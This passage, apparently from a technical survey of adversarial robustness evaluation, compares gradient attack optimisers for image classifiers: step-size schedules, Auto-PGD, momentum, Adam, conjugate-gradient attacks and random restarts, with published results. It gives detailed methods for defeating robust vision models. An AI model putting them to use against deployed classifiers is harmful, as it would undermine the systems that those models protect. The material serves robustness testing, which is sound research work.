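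The attacker can use the steps saved by stopping at a cycle to try new starting points. Doldo and colleagues tested this on seven CIFAR networks with 500 total steps per image, jumping to a new random point whenever a cycle appeared. Compared with stopping at the first cycle, this lowered robust accuracy by at most 0.34 percentage points. The guarantee that stopping at a cycle leaves the result unchanged does not directly extend to attacks with momentum or a changing step size, because their next point depends on more than the current one.

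### Preset schedules

The simplest schedule reduces the step size at times fixed in advance. Gowal and colleagues recommend starting to tune PGD with the Adam optimiser, the margin loss and a step size of 0.1, which is divided by ten halfway through the run and again three quarters of the way through.

These step sizes are absolute, so their effect depends on the budget. If pixel values range from 0 to 1, a step of 0.1 is a third of the usual MNIST budget of 0.3 but 3.2 times the CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255. Adam moves each input value by roughly the step size when successive gradients agree. On CIFAR-10, this step is longer than the allowed interval of $2\epsilon$, so many values can jump from one limit to the other in the first half of the run. The steps become shorter than $\epsilon$ only after the first cut.

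Gowal and colleagues found that a step-size schedule can partly offset how gradient obfuscation weakens attacks, without many steps. They also say that the right schedule depends on the optimiser, model and dataset, and that their values need tuning in each case.

A cosine schedule shortens the step smoothly. Antoniou and colleagues describe one by Ma and colleagues that goes from $2\epsilon$ to zero. In the usual form of such a schedule, the step size after $k$ of $K$ steps is

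$$\alpha_k = \epsilon\left(1 + \cos\frac{\pi k}{K}\right).$$

The step size still equals $\epsilon$ halfway through. In a run of 100 steps, it falls below $\epsilon/4$ only after step 77, which leaves fewer than a quarter of the steps for fine adjustment.

A third type of schedule waits until the attack has succeeded. Rony, Granger and colleagues (2020), in *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks*, look for the smallest change that makes the model err, without a fixed budget. Their attack minimises the size of the change plus a penalty for a correct classification, and adjusts the weight of the penalty during the run. The step size stays constant until the attack finds a first adversarial example. It then decays exponentially and reaches a hundredth of its initial value at the end of the run. If the first success comes at step $k_0$ of $N$, the step size afterwards is

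$$\alpha_k = \alpha_0 \cdot 100^{-(k-k_0)/(N-k_0)}.$$

In a 1,000-step run that first succeeds at step 200, the step size falls to a tenth of its initial value by step 600.

The attack also adapts the initial step size to each image by searching for the value at which the first update changes the image by a set distance, typically about a tenth of the distance the attacker expects to need. The same rule therefore works for distance measures with very different scales.

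Rony and colleagues call the constant phase exploration and the decaying phase exploitation. In their attack, the decay begins only after the first error, and its purpose is to make a successful change smaller. An attacker with a fixed budget who only needs the model to err could stop at $k_0$ and never use the decay.

### The Auto-PGD algorithm

Auto-PGD determines during the run whether to shorten the step. Croce and Hein designed it so that the user sets only the number of iterations.

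Let $z_k$ be the altered image after $k$ steps, $g_k$ the gradient of $J$ there and $P$ the projection onto the allowed set. For a maximum-norm limit, each update has two parts:

$$v_{k+1} = P\big(z_k - \alpha_k\,\mathrm{sign}(g_k)\big),$$

$$z_{k+1} = P\big(z_k + 0.75\,(v_{k+1} - z_k) + 0.25\,(z_k - z_{k-1})\big).$$

The first line is an ordinary PGD step. The second adds momentum by moving three quarters of the way to the PGD point and adding a quarter of the previous move. Croce and Hein included momentum because the early steps are very long and they wanted to keep some influence from the previous direction. The first update has no previous move, so it is a plain PGD step.

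The initial step size is $2\epsilon$, the full width of the allowed interval. A sign step of this length takes an input value from any starting point to one of its limits.

At certain checkpoints, the algorithm decides whether to halve the step. It does so if either of two conditions holds:

1. Fewer than 75% of the steps since the previous checkpoint lowered $J$.
2. The algorithm did not halve the step at the previous checkpoint, and the lowest $J$ found so far has not improved since then.

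After halving the step size, the algorithm restarts from the point with the lowest $J$ so far. If neither condition holds, it keeps the step size and the current point. At the end, it returns the best point of the whole run.

A cycle of two points always meets the first condition, because $J$ falls on only half of the steps. The second condition is needed for longer cycles. If $J$ falls slightly on three steps out of four and rises sharply on the fourth, 75% of the steps are successful, so the first condition may never be met even though the best value has stopped improving.

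The checkpoints are at fixed fractions $p_j$ of the run, rounded up to whole steps. They start from $p_0 = 0$ and $p_1 = 0.22$ and then follow

$$p_{j+1} = p_j + \max(p_j - p_{j-1} - 0.03,\ 0.06).$$

Each interval is 0.03 shorter than the one before, down to a minimum of 0.06, so the lengths are 0.22, 0.19, 0.16, 0.13, 0.10, 0.07, 0.06 and 0.06. For 100 iterations, the checkpoints fall at steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. At step 22, the first condition applies if fewer than 17 of the 22 steps lowered $J$. If the algorithm halves the step size at every checkpoint, the step size is $\epsilon$ after step 22, $\epsilon/4$ after step 57, $\epsilon/16$ after step 80 and $\epsilon/128$ for the final step.

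The table compares the schedules for a 100-step run with $\epsilon = 8/255$. Step sizes are in multiples of $\epsilon$, and the Auto-PGD column shows the fastest possible decay, in which the step size halves at every checkpoint.

| Step | Fixed at ε/4 | Tenfold cuts from 0.1 | Cosine from 2ε | Auto-PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.25 | 3.19 | 1.95 | 2.00 |
| 30 | 0.25 | 3.19 | 1.59 | 1.00 |
| 60 | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.69 | 0.25 |
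| 85 | 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.11 | 0.06 |
| 95 | 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

In the example with the minimum at 0.3, the long early steps delay progress. To keep the arithmetic simple, the run omits the momentum term and starts at 0. With a step of $2\epsilon$ it jumps between the two limits, and with a step of $\epsilon$ it alternates between 1 and 0, so none of the first 41 steps improves on the starting point. With shorter steps, the best point moves to 0.5, 0.25, 0.3125 and finally about 0.297. A fixed step of $\epsilon/4$ reaches 0.25 on its first update but never gets closer. Auto-PGD starts more slowly but ends much nearer the minimum.

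Croce and Hein saw the same pattern on real networks, where the loss improved more slowly at first with a larger budget of iterations but ended at a better value. Because the checkpoints are set as fractions of the run, a longer run keeps taking large steps for longer. An attacker who plans 1,000 steps but stops after 100 will therefore usually do worse than one who planned 100 from the start.

### Auto-PGD against fixed steps

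Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with six versions of PGD on the 43 models from their comparison of losses. The six versions used fixed steps of $\epsilon/10$, $\epsilon/4$ and $2\epsilon$, each with and without momentum. Every attack had 100 iterations and five restarts. Auto-PGD reduced robust accuracy further than the best of the six on 32 models with cross-entropy, 37 with the margin loss and 35 with DLR.

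This comparison is demanding because it uses the best version of PGD for each model. The best version varied from model to model, and the differences between step sizes were large. The best single setting on average was momentum with a step of $\epsilon/4$. Auto-PGD reached a lower mean robust accuracy than that setting with all three losses.

| Loss | PGD with momentum, step ε/4 | Auto-PGD | Difference |
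|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 54.84% | 54.00% | 0.84 |
| Margin | 50.42% | 49.46% | 0.96 |
| DLR | 50.47% | 48.53% | 1.94 |

The average gain is one to two points, less than the four or more that PGD with momentum gained from replacing cross-entropy with either of the other losses. Both attacks in the table use the same momentum term, so momentum alone does not explain the gain. But they differ in both the schedule and the return to the best point, and the comparison cannot show how much each contributes.

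Auto-PGD does worse than PGD mainly on models whose defences mask their gradients. With the margin and DLR losses, some version of PGD beat it by more than one point only where the fixed step of $2\epsilon$ was the best of the three step sizes. On most other models, that step size was much worse than the shorter ones. Croce and Hein suggest that PGD with such long steps is in effect an informed random search. Each update jumps to a distant part of the allowed set, and if the local gradients are misleading, trying many distant points works better than following the gradients closely. Auto-PGD begins with the same step size but halves it when too few steps lower $J$. On a masked model, progress is poor at any step size, so Auto-PGD soon shortens the long steps that could have found an error.

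With cross-entropy loss, PGD also clearly beat Auto-PGD on two other models. On both, DLR loss was much more effective than cross-entropy, so the choice of loss mattered more than the schedule. In all these cases, the AutoAttack ensemble reduced robust accuracy more than any version of PGD did.

The result on masked models seems at odds with Gowal and colleagues' finding that schedules help against gradient obfuscation. The length of the early phase may explain this discrepancy. On CIFAR-10, their recipe keeps the step size above $2\epsilon$ for half of the run, whereas Auto-PGD may reduce it from $2\epsilon$ after 22%. The two groups also used different optimisers and tested different models, so this explanation is uncertain.

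Doldo and colleagues dispute that Auto-PGD has any advantage. In their tests with cross-entropy on seven CIFAR networks, PGD with a fixed step of $\epsilon/4$ reduced robust accuracy more than Auto-PGD did on five, by 7 to 11 points on four of them. Croce and Hein also tested one of these four, a CIFAR-10 network by Carmon and colleagues. At the same budget of 8/255, they report 61.74% under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, whereas Doldo and colleagues report 69.35%, despite giving the attack five restarts of 100 steps each. This discrepancy suggests a problem in Doldo and colleagues' test, which may also explain the other large gaps.

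The figure for fixed-step PGD on this network is more plausible. Doldo and colleagues measured 62.02% with up to 500 steps and 62.01% with up to 1,000. Croce and Hein's figure for Auto-PGD is 61.74%, an advantage of about 0.3 points. A reasonable fixed step may therefore come close to an adaptive schedule on a network without masking, even though it does worse on average across many models.

### Whether decay escapes minima

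Decaying the step size can stop a run from oscillating and bring it closer to the bottom of the valley it is already in. If a schedule helps a run escape a poor valley, it must do so through its long steps.

The two-valley function from the discussion of local minima, $J(t) = (4t^2-1)^2 - 0.4t$, illustrates the difference. The model errs near $t = 0.51$ but not in the valley near $t = -0.49$. A run that starts on the wrong side, at $t = -0.6$, where $J$ is 0.43, alternates between $-0.6$ and $-0.35$ with sign steps of $\epsilon/4$. If the attacker repeatedly halves the step and returns to the best point each time, the run settles near $-0.49$, with $J$ at about 0.20. The decay has brought the run to the bottom of the valley as intended, but the attack still fails because the model makes no error there.

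If the run starts from the same point with a step of $2\epsilon$, again without momentum, it jumps back and forth between the limits at $-1$ and 1, where $J$ is high, so $-0.6$ remains the best point. After the first halving, the run returns there and takes a step of $\epsilon$, which carries it over the ridge to 0.4, where $J$ is $-0.03$ and the model errs. The fixed step of $2\epsilon$ would never have found this point, so the decay was necessary, but only because the shorter step happened to land in the better valley. A different starting point or a wider ridge could have changed the result.

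Late in a schedule, the search is almost entirely local. If Auto-PGD halves its step at every checkpoint of a 100-step run, the step sizes after step 80 add up to only about $0.73\epsilon$, so an input value at one end of its allowed interval can no longer reach the middle. A run that is in a poor region by then is likely to stay there. Escaping without starting over requires increasing the step size again, as in a warm restart.

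Measurements on real networks do not establish how much of the benefit comes from escaping a valley. Croce and Hein attribute the better final loss of longer runs to their longer exploration phase, but longer runs also take more short steps at the end, so better refinement could produce the same result. Two other findings suggest that refinement matters more on adversarially trained networks. Mądry's group found that runs from many random starts ended at similar losses, so changing valleys would gain little. In Doldo and colleagues' experiment, random jumps that moved the run to a new region lowered robust accuracy by at most a third of a percentage point.

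On masked models, the evidence suggests the opposite. A fixed step of $2\epsilon$, which hardly refines the perturbation, beat both the shorter steps and Auto-PGD. A more direct test would be to run the same schedule from the same starting points with initial steps of $\epsilon/4$ and $2\epsilon$, and count the images that only the longer initial step breaks.

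## The direction of each update: sign, momentum, Adam and conjugate gradients

The step-size schedule sets how far each update moves, and the update rule sets its direction. The usual PGD rule uses only the sign of the current gradient. Other rules keep the magnitudes of the gradient's components, average the gradient with earlier ones, or adjust it using its change since the previous step.

### Steepest descent under two norms

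The steepest direction depends on how the attacker measures the length of a step. If $g$ is the gradient of $J$, the argument behind FGSM, applied to a single step $v$ of length at most $\alpha$, gives

$$v = -\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(g) \quad \text{(maximum norm)}, \qquad v = -\alpha\,\frac{g}{\|g\|_2} \quad \text{(Euclidean norm)}.$$

The Euclidean result holds because a vector of fixed Euclidean length has the most negative dot product with $g$ when it points directly away from $g$. The predicted fall in $J$ is $\alpha\sum_i|g_i|$ for the sign step and $\alpha\|g\|_2$ for the Euclidean step.

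Taking the sign discards the relative sizes of the gradient's components. With $g = (0.01,\ 1)$, a sign step moves both values by $\alpha$, although the first contributes only 1% of the predicted fall. A Euclidean step barely moves the first value. A small gradient often means the value is already close to its own minimum, so a full step of $\alpha$ may overshoot.

The sign suits a maximum-norm budget. From the centre of the allowed set, one sign step of size $\epsilon$ takes every value exactly to its limit. A Euclidean step of the same overall length takes some values past their limits, where the projection cuts them back, and leaves most of the others short. If the gradient entries follow a normal distribution, the clipped Euclidean step's predicted fall in the attacker's objective is about 14% smaller than the sign step's. This disadvantage shrinks over many steps, because values that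 fell short can catch up. Gowal and colleagues add that normalising the gradient in either way often makes the step size easier to tune.

### Momentum and the Nesterov variant

Momentum replaces the current gradient with a running sum of past ones. In the form that Dong and colleagues introduced for adversarial attacks in 2018, mainly to improve transfer to other models, the update is

$$m_k = \mu\,m_{k-1} + \frac{g_k}{\|g_k\|_1}, \qquad z_{k+1} = P\big(z_k - \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(m_k)\big),$$

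where $m$ starts at zero, $P$ is the projection and $\mu$, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly old gradients fade. Dividing by $\|g_k\|_1$, the sum of the absolute entries, gives each gradient the same weight.

The argument for momentum is that a brief rise in $J$ should not reverse a search that has been going downhill for many steps. Let $J$ start at 0.5 at $t=0$, fall with slope $-1$ until $t = 0.35$, rise with slope 1 until $t = 0.55$, and then fall again with slope $-1$. The model errs above $t = 0.9$. With steps of 0.1, the plain sign update goes from 0 to 0.4, then alternates between 0.3 and 0.4. With momentum and $\mu = 1$, the sum of past gradients is $-4$ when the search reaches 0.4. The positive gradients at 0.4 and 0.5 raise it to $-2$, so the search crosses the peak at 0.55 and reaches the region where the model errs on the tenth step. With $\mu = 0.5$ it does not cross, because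 the sum is halved before each new gradient is added. The halved sum is always smaller than 1 in magnitude, so a single opposing gradient outweighs it.

The same persistence is harmful when it carries the run past the minimum the attacker wants. On $J(t) = |t-0.55| - 0.02$, the earlier example of oscillation, plain sign steps of 0.1 stay between 0.5 and 0.6, but with $\mu = 1$ the run continues to the limit at 1 before it turns round. A ridge can also be too wide for the accumulated sum to carry the run across, and momentum does not help in a flat region, because a sum of zero gradients is zero. If masking makes the gradients systematically misleading, averaging them does not correct the error.

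The Nesterov variant, which Lin and colleagues applied to attacks in 2020, computes $g_k$ at $z_k - \alpha\mu\,m_{k-1}$, roughly where the old momentum is about to carry the run. This works well on the oscillation example with $\mu = 1$, where the run stays between 0.5 and 0.6. It fails on the example with the ridge, because the look-ahead point is already on the rising slope when the run is at 0.2, and the run stalls between 0.3 and 0.4. The look-ahead also depends on how the attacker scales the gradients. If the absolute entries of each gradient are scaled to add up to 1, the look-ahead in an image with thousands of values is a tiny fraction of a step, so it is more sensible to scale them to a mean of 1.

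On the attacked model itself, momentum was part of the fixed-step setting that did best on average in Croce and Hein's comparison.

### Adam applied to an input

Adam keeps two running averages for each input value, one of the gradient and one of its square:

$$m_k = \beta_1 m_{k-1} + (1-\beta_1)\,g_k, \qquad v_k = \beta_2 v_{k-1} + (1-\beta_2)\,g_k^2 .$$

Both start at zero, so early values are too small. Adam corrects this by dividing each by the total weight it has received so far:

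$$\hat m_k = \frac{m_k}{1-\beta_1^k}, \qquad \hat v_k = \frac{v_k}{1-\beta_2^k}, \qquad z_{k+1} = P\Big(z_k - \alpha\,\frac{\hat m_k}{\sqrt{\hat v_k}+\eta}\Big).$$

All operations apply to each input value separately, and $\eta$ is a tiny constant, usually $10^{-8}$, that prevents division by zero.

Suppose Adam uses $\beta_1 = 0.9$ and $\beta_2 = 0.999$, and two successive gradients are $(0.01,\ 1)$ and $(-0.01,\ 1)$. At the first step, $\hat m_1 = g_1$ and $\sqrt{\hat v_1} = |g_1|$, so the ratio $\hat m_1 / \sqrt{\hat v_1}$ is 1 in each coordinate. Adam's update therefore equals the sign step, and both coordinates decrease by $\alpha$.

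At the second step, the first value has

$$m_2 = 0.9 \times 0.001 - 0.1 \times 0.01 = -0.0001, \qquad \hat m_2 = \frac{-0.0001}{0.19} \approx -0.00053,$$

while $\sqrt{\hat v_2} = 0.01$. The ratio is about $-0.053$, so the first value moves back by only 5% of a full step. The second value again moves by a full step. The sign rule moves both by $\alpha$ and returns the first value to where it began.

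Adam's step therefore doesn't depend on the overall scale of a value's gradient, as with the sign update, but it does depend on how consistent that gradient is. If the gradient keeps alternating in sign at equal magnitude, the moves eventually settle at $(1-\beta_1)/(1+\beta_1)$ of a full step, again 5%. Auto-PGD's momentum damps the same alternation far less. With its weights of 0.75 and 0.25, the moves settle at 60% of a full step if the projection doesn't alter them.

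This damping may explain why Gowal and colleagues found Adam less sensitive to the step size than other optimisers, and the most consistent overall. Even with their initial step size of about $3.2\epsilon$ on CIFAR-10, a value whose gradient keeps alternating in sign would eventually move by only about $0.17\epsilon$ per step.

Adam also has weaknesses that the sign update lacks. With $\beta_2 = 0.999$, the average of squares covers roughly the last 1,000 steps, more than most attacks take. If a value's gradient is 1 for ten steps and then 0.01 for fifty, Adam's last step is only about 3% of $\alpha$, even though the gradient never changed sign. If a gradient stays as small as $10^{-10}$, $\eta$ dominates the denominator and the step shrinks to about 1% of $\alpha$. Gowal and colleagues found cases where the sign update worked better, for example on networks with activations that saturate,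 such as the sigmoid. Saturation produces very small gradients, so either weakness could be the reason.

### Conflicting evidence on Adam

Carlini and Wagner made Adam popular for attacks in 2017. According to Gowal and colleagues, Carlini and Wagner proposed it as a replacement for regular gradient descent, so their choice is little evidence of how Adam compares with the sign update.

Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, made that comparison and report that Adam consistently gave the stronger attack, but they give no figures that isolate the optimiser. Across 12 CIFAR-10 networks, their Adam attack left robust accuracy 0.9 to 4.0 percentage points lower than their sign attack. But the sign attack took 20 fixed steps of $\epsilon/10$, whereas the Adam attack took 200 steps with a decaying step size and had 20 restarts. Those differences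 alone could produce a gap of that size. The loss may also have contributed, because the Adam attack used the difference between logits and sign attacks of this kind usually use cross-entropy. Gowal and Qin also co-authored each other's papers, so the two favourable reports are not independent.

Xie and colleagues published more direct evidence in 2024. They ran eight attacks for 100 steps on six robust networks, three for CIFAR-10 and three for ImageNet, once with Adam and once with sign steps. They conclude that Adam does not significantly improve the attack, but their table suggests that it made every attack weaker. Each entry holds two numbers, and in 46 of the 48 entries the second equals the sign-step result in the paper's main tables, so the first must be Adam's. The first number is the higher robust accuracy in every entry. For six variants of PGD, Adam left robust accuracy 0.6 to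 2.5 points higher. For two attacks that change their loss after 25 steps, the difference was 2.1 to 6.5 points.

The two groups tested very different versions of Adam.

| | Qin and colleagues | Xie and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | Difference between logits | Several, including cross-entropy and margin |
| Steps | 200, with 20 restarts | 100 |
| Adam's step size | 0.1 in pixel values, then 0.01 and 0.001 | 0.05 in a rescaled variable, no schedule described |
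| How the change stays within $\epsilon$ | Projection | Tanh function |
| Result | Adam stronger, no isolated figures | Adam weaker in all 48 comparisons |

The choice of loss function cannot explain why Adam did worse than sign steps in the 2024 test. Even with the margin loss, which is close to the one Qin's group used, Adam left robust accuracy 0.6 to 1.2 points higher than sign steps did.

The step size is a more likely cause. Xie and colleagues write the change as $\delta = \epsilon\tanh(w)$ and let Adam adjust $w$, so the change never exceeds the budget. With a step size of 0.05, a value whose gradient never changes sign takes about 40 steps to go from the centre to $w = 2$, which is 96% of its limit. Going from there to $w = -2$ takes another 80. A 100-step run can therefore hardly cross the allowed interval once, whereas Qin's version could cross it in a single step. The tanh also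 flattens near the limits. At $w = 2$, a small change in $w$ moves the pixel only 7% as far as it would at the centre, so the attack is slow to correct a value that has gone to the wrong side.

Projection can also delay Adam's response to a change in the gradient. If the gradient pushes a value against its limit for a long time and then reverses at the same magnitude, Adam's average keeps pointing outwards for six steps, so the value starts to move only on the seventh. This delay is minor in a run of 200 steps but serious in one of 20. Attacks that switch losses may have a similar delay, because Adam's averages still reflect the old loss unless the attacker resets them at the switch. This could be why Adam did worst on the two attacks that change their loss.

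The 2024 figures show that one slow configuration of Adam is worse than well-chosen sign steps, but the evidence does not show whether Adam is generally stronger or weaker than the sign update. Settling the question would require testing both rules with the same loss, projection and number of gradient calls, and tuning the step size and schedule separately for each.

### The Auto Conjugate Gradient attack

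The conjugate gradient method addresses a weakness of steepest descent in long, narrow valleys, where each step partly undoes the previous one. For example, on $J(u,v) = \tfrac12(u^2 + 9v^2)$, steepest descent with the best possible step length goes from $(9,\ 1)$ to $(7.2,\ -0.8)$ and then to $(5.76,\ 0.64)$. Each step removes only a fifth of the remaining distance to the minimum at $(0,\ 0)$. The conjugate gradient method makes the same first step, but then combines the new gradient with the previous direction and reaches the minimum on its second step. On a strictly convex quadratic function of $n$ variables, it needs at most $n$ steps if each has the best possible length.

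Yamamura, Sato and colleagues (2022), in *Diversified Adversarial Attacks based on Conjugate Gradient Method*, adapted it to attacks as Auto Conjugate Gradient, or ACG. With $y_k = g_k - g_{k-1}$ for the latest change in the gradient, the update is

$$\beta_k = \frac{g_k \cdot y_k}{s_{k-1}\cdot y_k}, \qquad s_k = -g_k + \beta_k\,s_{k-1}, \qquad z_{k+1} = P\big(z_k + \alpha_k\,\mathrm{sign}(s_k)\big).$$

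The first direction is $s_0 = -g_0$, and the attack sets $\beta_k$ to zero if its denominator is zero. The formula for $\beta_k$ makes $s_k$ perpendicular to $y_k$, so on a quadratic function the new move does not disturb the progress made along the previous one. This $\beta_k$ is unrelated to Adam's two constants.

ACG takes its step-size schedule from Auto-PGD but omits the momentum term. Because it does not search for the best step length and uses only the signs of $s_k$, the convergence guarantee for quadratic functions no longer applies.

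A small example shows how far the direction can depart from the gradient. Suppose the first gradient is $(-1,\ -1)$ and the second is $(-0.9,\ -0.7)$. PGD raises both values on both steps. For ACG, $s_0 = (1,\ 1)$, $y_1 = (0.1,\ 0.3)$ and $\beta_1 = -0.3/0.4 = -0.75$, so

$$s_1 = (0.9,\ 0.7) - 0.75\,(1,\ 1) = (0.15,\ -0.05).$$

ACG raises the first value but lowers the second, although both gradients indicate that raising the second would reduce $J$. The predicted fall in $J$ is $0.2\alpha$, compared with $1.6\alpha$ for PGD. The negative $\beta_1$ cancels most of what the two gradients share, and taking the sign then enlarges the small remainder to a full step. ACG therefore makes less immediate progress than PGD in order to reach a different part of the allowed set.

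### Results on 64 models

Yamamura and colleagues compared ACG with Auto-PGD on 64 robust models from RobustBench (42 for CIFAR-10, 17 for CIFAR-100 and 5 for ImageNet). Both attacks used the margin loss, 100 steps and five restarts, the first of which began at the centre of the allowed set. ACG found more adversarial examples on 63 of the 64 models.

ACG's gains were mostly small. The paper reports attack success as a share of all test images, so each point gained lowers robust accuracy by one point. The median gain over all 64 models was about 0.45 points, and on 62 of them the gain was between 0.14 and 1.18. The other two were a CIFAR-10 network by Ding and colleagues, where ACG gained 6.10 points, and a CIFAR-100 network, where it did 0.22 points worse. With the DLR loss, ACG was ahead on all 64.

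The group chose its formula for $\beta_k$ from seven candidates by comparing success rates on three of these models. The results for those three, which include Ding's network, are therefore not an independent test. ACG still does consistently better on the other 61 models.

ACG takes about as long per step as Auto-PGD. On Ding's network, one run took 6 minutes 57 seconds with ACG and 6 minutes 45 seconds with Auto-PGD, and five restarts took about 21 and 22 minutes respectively. ACG was slower to converge, as its success rate was still rising at the end, when Auto-PGD's had almost levelled off after a quick rise. ACG saves computation by needing fewer restarts. On 49 of the 64 models, one ACG run did at least as well as Auto-PGD with five restarts. A single ACG run of 500 steps also did about as well as five runs of 100, which suggests that the variety in its search comes more from the update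 than from random starting points.

### Why the conjugate direction helps

The clearest evidence that ACG searches more diversely is how often the leading wrong class changes, since this is the only wrong class the margin loss uses. On CIFAR-10, it changed at least once during the run for 42.47% of images under ACG and 1.36% under Auto-PGD. ACG succeeded where Auto-PGD failed on 0.68% of all attacked images, and for 96% of these the two attacks ended on different wrong classes. When both attacks succeeded, they ended on different classes for only 6% of images. ACG therefore seems to avoid the failure described earlier, in which following the leading wrong class takes the run away from a lower-scoring one that could have given a successful attack.

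Yamamura and colleagues also measured how widely each search spread. Their Diversity Index takes the last ten points of a run, connects every pair closer than a threshold, and measures how tightly the connected points cluster. It averages the result over all thresholds, and is low if the points form tight groups. The index was higher for ACG than for Auto-PGD, particularly while the steps were long. ACG also moved further per update, and the projection cancelled less of its movement. Auto-PGD kept stepping towards the same place outside the budget, and the projection kept returning it to nearly the same point, much like the cycles that Doldo and colleagues observed with fixed steps.

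Switching rules partway through a run comes closer to testing whether diversity causes the extra successes than comparing index values does. On Ding's network, Auto-PGD alone succeeded on 49.67% of images and ACG alone on 55.77%. An attack that used conjugate directions only while the step size was $2\epsilon$, and ordinary gradients afterwards, also reached 55.77%. Starting with gradients and switching to conjugate directions when the step size fell to $\epsilon$ gave only 50.85%, and later switches gave almost no benefit. The whole gain on this network therefore came from the first, longest steps. The timing may differ on other models, since ACG's gain here is five times its gain on any of them.

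Negative values of $\beta_k$ also appear to be essential. Many implementations of conjugate gradients replace them with zero, which would have affected 30% to 41% of ACG's updates on the three networks where this was tested. The replacement reduced ACG's gains over Auto-PGD from 0.24, 0.44 and 6.10 points to $-0.03$, $-0.08$ and 1.01. Most of the benefit therefore comes from negative $\beta_k$, the part of the update that departs most from ordinary descent. It is less clear whether conjugacy itself matters. Comparing ACG with an attack that randomly flips some signs during the long steps would show whether any sufficiently varied direction works as well.

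The choice of loss and schedule can matter more than the conjugate direction. Xie and colleagues compared ACG with their own two-stage attack on seven CIFAR-10 models, with 100 steps each. Their attack uses sign steps, the probability margin and a cosine schedule. ACG left higher robust accuracy on all seven models. On five, the gap was 0.91 to 0.98 points, about twice ACG's median gain over Auto-PGD. For the other two, the table lists identical ACG results even though the networks differ, so at least one is probably a copying error.

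### Second-order methods

Unlike conjugate gradients, Newton's method uses the full matrix of second derivatives, the Hessian. This matrix has about 9.4 million entries for a CIFAR-10 image and about 23 billion for an ImageNet image with 150,528 colour values, which would take up 91 gigabytes in single precision. Gowal and colleagues note that most attacks avoid higher-order methods for efficiency, although such methods could be practical for inputs with few dimensions.

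Newton's method also fails on the margin loss of many image classifiers. These classifiers use the activation $\max(0, x)$, which makes their logits piecewise linear in the input. The Hessian of the margin loss is therefore zero almost everywhere and can't be inverted to compute a step. ACG and L-BFGS partly avoid this problem because they compare gradients at two points, and the gradient changes from one linear piece to the next.

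Recent work has stayed with first-order methods. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2025), a survey of attacks on computer vision, describes progress since FGSM and PGD in terms of momentum, adaptive step sizes and better transfer. Doldo and colleagues (2025) and Zou and colleagues (2026) still used PGD and Auto-PGD as their main gradient attacks. None of these papers gives evidence that a second-order or newer optimiser beats well-tuned sign steps in a white-box attack.

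## Starting points and restarts

For a given loss, step size and update rule, the path of a PGD run depends on where it starts, so an attacker whose run has failed can try again from a different starting point. Papers use "restart" for this and for three other procedures.

- A random restart abandons the run and begins another at a new random point of the allowed set. The attacker keeps the best result of all runs.
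- An output-diversified start also begins a new run, but first moves the random point to a place where the model's scores are unusual.
- A return to the best point, as in Auto-PGD, continues the same run from the lowest attack loss found so far.
- A warm restart continues the same run from the current point, but with a large step size again.

### The arithmetic of random restarts

If one run finds an adversarial example for an image with probability $p$, then $n$ independent runs find at least one with probability $1-(1-p)^n$. For $p = 0.2$ and 20 runs, this is $1 - 0.8^{20}$, or 98.8%.

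The formula holds for a single image if the attacker draws the starting points independently. It is misleading for a whole test set because $p$ varies between images. Suppose $p$ is 0.4 for half of the images and zero for the rest. One run breaks 20% of them on average, but 20 runs break only 50%. For a given average $p$, variation between images can only lower the share of images that repeated runs break.

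A restart has almost no chance of finding an error that earlier runs missed when nearly all starting points share one basin, the region from which descent leads to the same minimum. If one start in 1,000 leads to an error, 20 runs have a 2% chance of finding one, and a 95% chance requires about 3,000 runs. Twenty failed runs are therefore weak evidence that an image is safe. Even if each run had a 14% chance of success, all 20 would fail about 5% of the time.

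Tashiro, Song and Ermon (2020), in *Diversity Can Be Transferred*, measured the effect of random restarts on six published CIFAR-10 defences, using 20-step PGD with the margin loss. Going from one random start to 20 lowered robust accuracy by only 0.4 to 3.2 percentage points. On one network, it fell from 62.63% to 61.93%. If every image had the same chance of still being classified correctly after a run, 20 starts would have lowered robust accuracy to about 0.01%, so for most images that chance must have been close to either zero or one.

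### Logit pairing under many restarts

Random restarts matter more when the loss surface has many poor minima. In *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018) proposed a defence of the same name, which trains a network to give similar logits to an image and its adversarial version. They reported that it raised ImageNet accuracy under white-box PGD from 1.5% to 27.9%. They also proposed two variants that take less computation and need no adversarial images: clean logit pairing, which pairs unaltered images, and logit squeezing, which penalises large logits.

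In *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) tested all three variants. They trained the networks for the two variants that take less compute to train themselves, because Kannan's group had not released any. On 1,000 MNIST images with $\epsilon = 0.3$, they first ran PGD with common default settings, 40 steps of size $\epsilon/30$. After a grid search, they used 200 steps of size about $0.65\epsilon$, first from one random start and then from 10,000. The table gives the robust accuracy.

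| Training method | Default, 1 start | Tuned, 1 start | Tuned, 10,000 starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean logit pairing | 62.4% | 29.1% | 4.1% |
| Logit squeezing | 70.6% | 39.0% | 5.0% |
| Adversarial logit pairing | 96.0% | 93.8% | 88.9% |
| Adversarial training | 95.2% | 92.7% | 88.0% |
| Adversarial training with adversarial logit pairing | 96.6% | 93.8% | 85.7% |

For logit squeezing, the tuned settings lowered accuracy by 31.6 percentage points, and restarts lowered it by another 34.0. The final attack used 2 million gradient calls per image. On CIFAR-10, with $\epsilon = 16/255$, tuning caused most of the drop, lowering the accuracy of logit squeezing from 27.0% to 7.0%. Using 100 restarts then lowered it to 1.7%.

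Mosbach and colleagues also plotted the final loss of all 10,000 runs for individual MNIST images on the network with clean logit pairing. For some images, only a rare start brought the probability of the correct class below 0.1, which guarantees misclassification because one of the other nine classes must then have a higher probability. A tester using 20 restarts would probably have counted these images as robust.

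Adversarial logit pairing did better on MNIST, and Mosbach and colleagues conclude that it may provide some robustness, though much less than claimed. Adding it to adversarial training seemed to raise accuracy by 1.1 points against a tuned attack with one start, but after 10,000 starts the combination was 2.3 points less accurate than adversarial training alone. Part of that gap could be chance, since the test used 1,000 images. A model that Kannan's group had released for Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, did much worse. Its accuracy under a targeted attack fell from 31.8% with default settings to 10.0% with tuned ones and 3.6% with 100 restarts.

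### Starts chosen for diverse outputs

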